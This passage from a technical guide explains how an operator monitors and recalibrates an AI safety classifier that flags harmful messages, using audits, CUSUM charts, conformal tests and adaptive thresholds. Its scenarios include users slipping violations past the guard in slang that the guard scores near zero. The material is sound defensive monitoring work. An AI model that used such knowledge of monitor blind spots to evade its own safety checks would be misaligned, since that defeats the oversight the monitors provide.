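The table uses the support service to show which signals respond to which changes. It compares an ordinary day with three alternatives. In the first, news coverage doubles the number of allowed messages about self-harm, as in the earlier example. In the second, users start sending 100 extra violations a day in slang that the guard scores near 0. In the third, the service extends its ban to half of the messages about self-harm that it previously allowed.

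| Change | Flag rate | Violations among flagged | Violations among passed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 25% | 0.2% | 10% |
| News coverage | 10.8% | 17% | 0.2% | 10% |
| New slang | 7.2% | 25% | 1.3% | 40% |
| Wider ban | 7.3% | 49% | 0.4% | 10% |

The flag rate responds clearly only to the news coverage. Even then, it doesn't show whether the extra flags are violations.

### Auditing passed and flagged messages

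Many services review only the messages the guard flags, because those reviews happen anyway. At the support service, the new slang would quadruple the miss rate, but reviewers would still find violations in 25% of flagged messages, because the extra missed violations are all in messages that nobody reads.

Refitting on such reviews can make the problem worse. If the service treats every unflagged message as allowed, the 20 violations that the guard misses each day enter the calibration set with the wrong label, and the fitted probability for unflagged messages falls to zero. If the service instead leaves unflagged messages out, the labels are correct but the curve below the threshold is a guess. User appeals provide few of the missing labels, because they mostly concern wrongly blocked messages.

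The remedy is to label a random sample of both passed and flagged messages on a fixed schedule:

1. Choose a daily number from each group, such as 20 passed and 20 flagged messages, and record each message's chance of selection.
2. Mix the two groups before review, so that the reviewer can't tell which messages the guard flagged.
3. Track the share of violations in each group separately.
4. Weight the groups by their share of traffic to estimate prevalence and the miss rate.

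Detecting the slang takes about a month at that rate. A sample of 600 passed messages would contain 1.3 violations on average before the change and 7.7 after it. If the service investigates whenever it finds four or more, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% and the chance of detecting the slang is about 95%. About 3,000 of the new violations get through during that month. Sampling more heavily from middling scores would shorten the delay for violations that score in that range, but not for slang that scores near 0.

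The audit should continue even when automatic monitors raise no alarm. Sandoval and Topcu also simulated several new categories of harm, one after another, and added each to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic after updating the system. Two later categories, material harm and fraud, raised no alarm. Their system collected labels only after an alarm, so it collected none to show whether these categories had done any damage.

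### Repeated tests and false alarms

Even if calibration never changed, testing the audit results every day with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Weekly tests would have a 93% chance of raising at least one over the same period, assuming they are independent. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) therefore proposes a calibration monitor that limits the chance of raising any false alarm, however long it runs.

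A simple test of this kind compares two explanations of the audit. Let $p_0$ be the expected share of violations among flagged messages and $p_1$ a lower share that the operator wants to detect. For each audited message, $y_i$ is 1 if it is a violation and 0 if not. After $n$ messages, the evidence for a fall is

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{y_i}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{1-y_i}$$

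If the share is still $p_0$, the chance that $M_n$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the operator can check it after every message. For the news coverage, $p_0$ is 0.247 and $p_1$ is 0.167, so each violation multiplies $M_n$ by 0.68 and each allowed message multiplies it by 1.11. Once the coverage begins, $M_n$ takes about 160 audited flags to reach 20, or eight days at 20 a day.

This test is slow to detect a late change because $M_n$ shrinks toward zero while nothing changes. After 1,000 audits without a change, detecting the news coverage would take more than 1,200 further audits. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by adding up the logarithms of the same factors and resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. However, a CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator has to choose an alarm level that makes false alarms rare enough.

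*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies CUSUM charts to predicted probabilities. The method needs only the probabilities and the actual outcomes, so an operator with audit labels can use it with any guard. It tests whether a two-parameter curve, equivalent to Platt scaling on log-odds, would now fit better than the existing probabilities. In the paper's demonstration, the researchers fitted the initial calibration to the monitoring data so that the chart would start out calibrated. An operator with ten labeled violations can't do that. If the operator's original estimate was wrong, the chart may raise an alarm even though the traffic hasn't changed. The operator still needs to refit, but can't conclude from the alarm alone that users' behavior has shifted.

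An operator can also use conformal p-values in a sequential test. If the operator ranks each new score among all earlier ones, breaking ties at random, the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as the messages are exchangeable, so a long run of small p-values is evidence of change. Like other tests without labels, this one would miss the support service's wider ban, because the ban doesn't change any scores.

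### Adaptive thresholds

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold after each labeled outcome instead of waiting for an alarm. To control the miss rate, let $e_i$ be 1 if the guard missed the $i$-th labeled violation and 0 if it caught it. With a target $\alpha$ and step size $\eta$, a simple update is

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \eta\,(\alpha - e_i)$$

A miss lowers the threshold and a catch raises it slightly. Adding up the updates over $T$ violations shows that the average miss rate must be close to the target:

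$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} e_i - \alpha\right| = \frac{|t_1 - t_{T+1}|}{\eta T} \le \frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}$$

The last step holds because the threshold can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, since the guard misses nothing below 0 and everything above 1. The proof requires no assumptions about the messages, so the bound holds under drift and even against attackers.

The bound is weak when violations are rare. With a step size of 0.05 and 59 labeled violations, the average miss rate could be 36 percentage points from the target. Guaranteeing a rate within five points takes 420 violations, or about 21,000 random labels at 2% prevalence. A step size of 0.5 would need only 60 violations, but each miss would lower the threshold by almost half the scale. The bound also covers only the average over time, so the guard could miss far too many violations in one week and flag far too many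 messages in the next.

Adaptive thresholds also depend on labels for messages the classifier passes. If the service reviews only flagged messages, it never records a miss, and every confirmed violation raises the threshold. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.05, 160 confirmed violations would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which would take about a day at the support service. For most operators with few labels, a fixed threshold with a regular audit is safer.

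### When to refit

Some changes make refitting necessary without any statistical test. The operator can usually keep part of its earlier work, depending on what changed.

| What changed | Old labels | Old scores | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard version, or prompt wording with the same policy | Valid | Out of date | Score the labeled messages again, then refit |
| Local rule, with no change to the guard's prompt | Partly wrong | Valid | Relabel the messages that the new rule affects, then refit |
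| Policy text in the guard's prompt, to match a new rule | Partly wrong | Out of date | Relabel and score again, then refit |
| User group, language or product | Valid, but for the wrong mix | Valid, but for the wrong mix | Label a new random sample |

The first row is cheap only if the operator has kept the text of its calibration messages as well as their scores.

In the guide to its own guard, 0DIN recommends recalibrating on a fresh labeled sample about once a quarter and after every upgrade, because a new version scores prompts differently. It also warns that a threshold chosen in a quiet period may be too loose during a coordinated wave of attacks, and that a new version may have been trained on some of the operator's calibration examples. If the best threshold has moved a lot, 0DIN advises finding out why before adopting the new one, since the fresh sample may be unrepresentative.

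Calibration can also depend on how an operator runs the same version. 0DIN's hosted service splits prompts longer than 512 tokens and scores each part, while its sample code for running the guard locally cuts them off at that length. An operator who switches between the two should recheck the threshold if many of its messages are long.

Small prompt edits can make a refit necessary, which is easy to overlook. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance* tested 15 wordings of the same instruction. Across those wordings, the standard deviation of a single input's score averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The paper also cites Hu's finding that paraphrasing a policy changed false alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points. Even an edit meant only to improve readability therefore calls for scoring the calibration messages again.

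Before switching to a new guard version, the operator can run it alongside the old one. At fixed thresholds, the two versions' error rates can differ only because of messages they classify differently. If they disagree on 1% of 10,000 messages, labeling those 100 shows which version makes fewer errors on that traffic. Those labels don't show how many violations both versions miss, so the random audit is still necessary.

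After an alarm, the operator also has to decide how much old data to keep. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for clinical models, describes a system that tracks calibration error over an adjustable window. When the error passes a limit, the system identifies a recent stretch of stable data to use for recalibration. If there are only a few violations a month, that stretch may contain too few to estimate anything but a new intercept.

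Sandoval and Topcu's experiments give a rough idea of how many labels a more ambitious update needs. After each alarm, they retrained the small models that correct the guard's verdicts, using up to four batches of 300 labels, and tested the result on another 300. The updated system passed in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels in total. In most of the other cases, it didn't pass even with all the remaining labeled data, about 1,800 to 3,700 examples.

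Passing that test is weak evidence of improvement. The test allowed recall to be up to five points lower than before the change, and each recall measurement had a standard error of three to seven points. Retraining raised recall in only 44 of the 79 successful cases. An operator who refits after an alarm should therefore compare the new fit with the old one on fresh labels, and keep the old one if the difference is within the margin of error.
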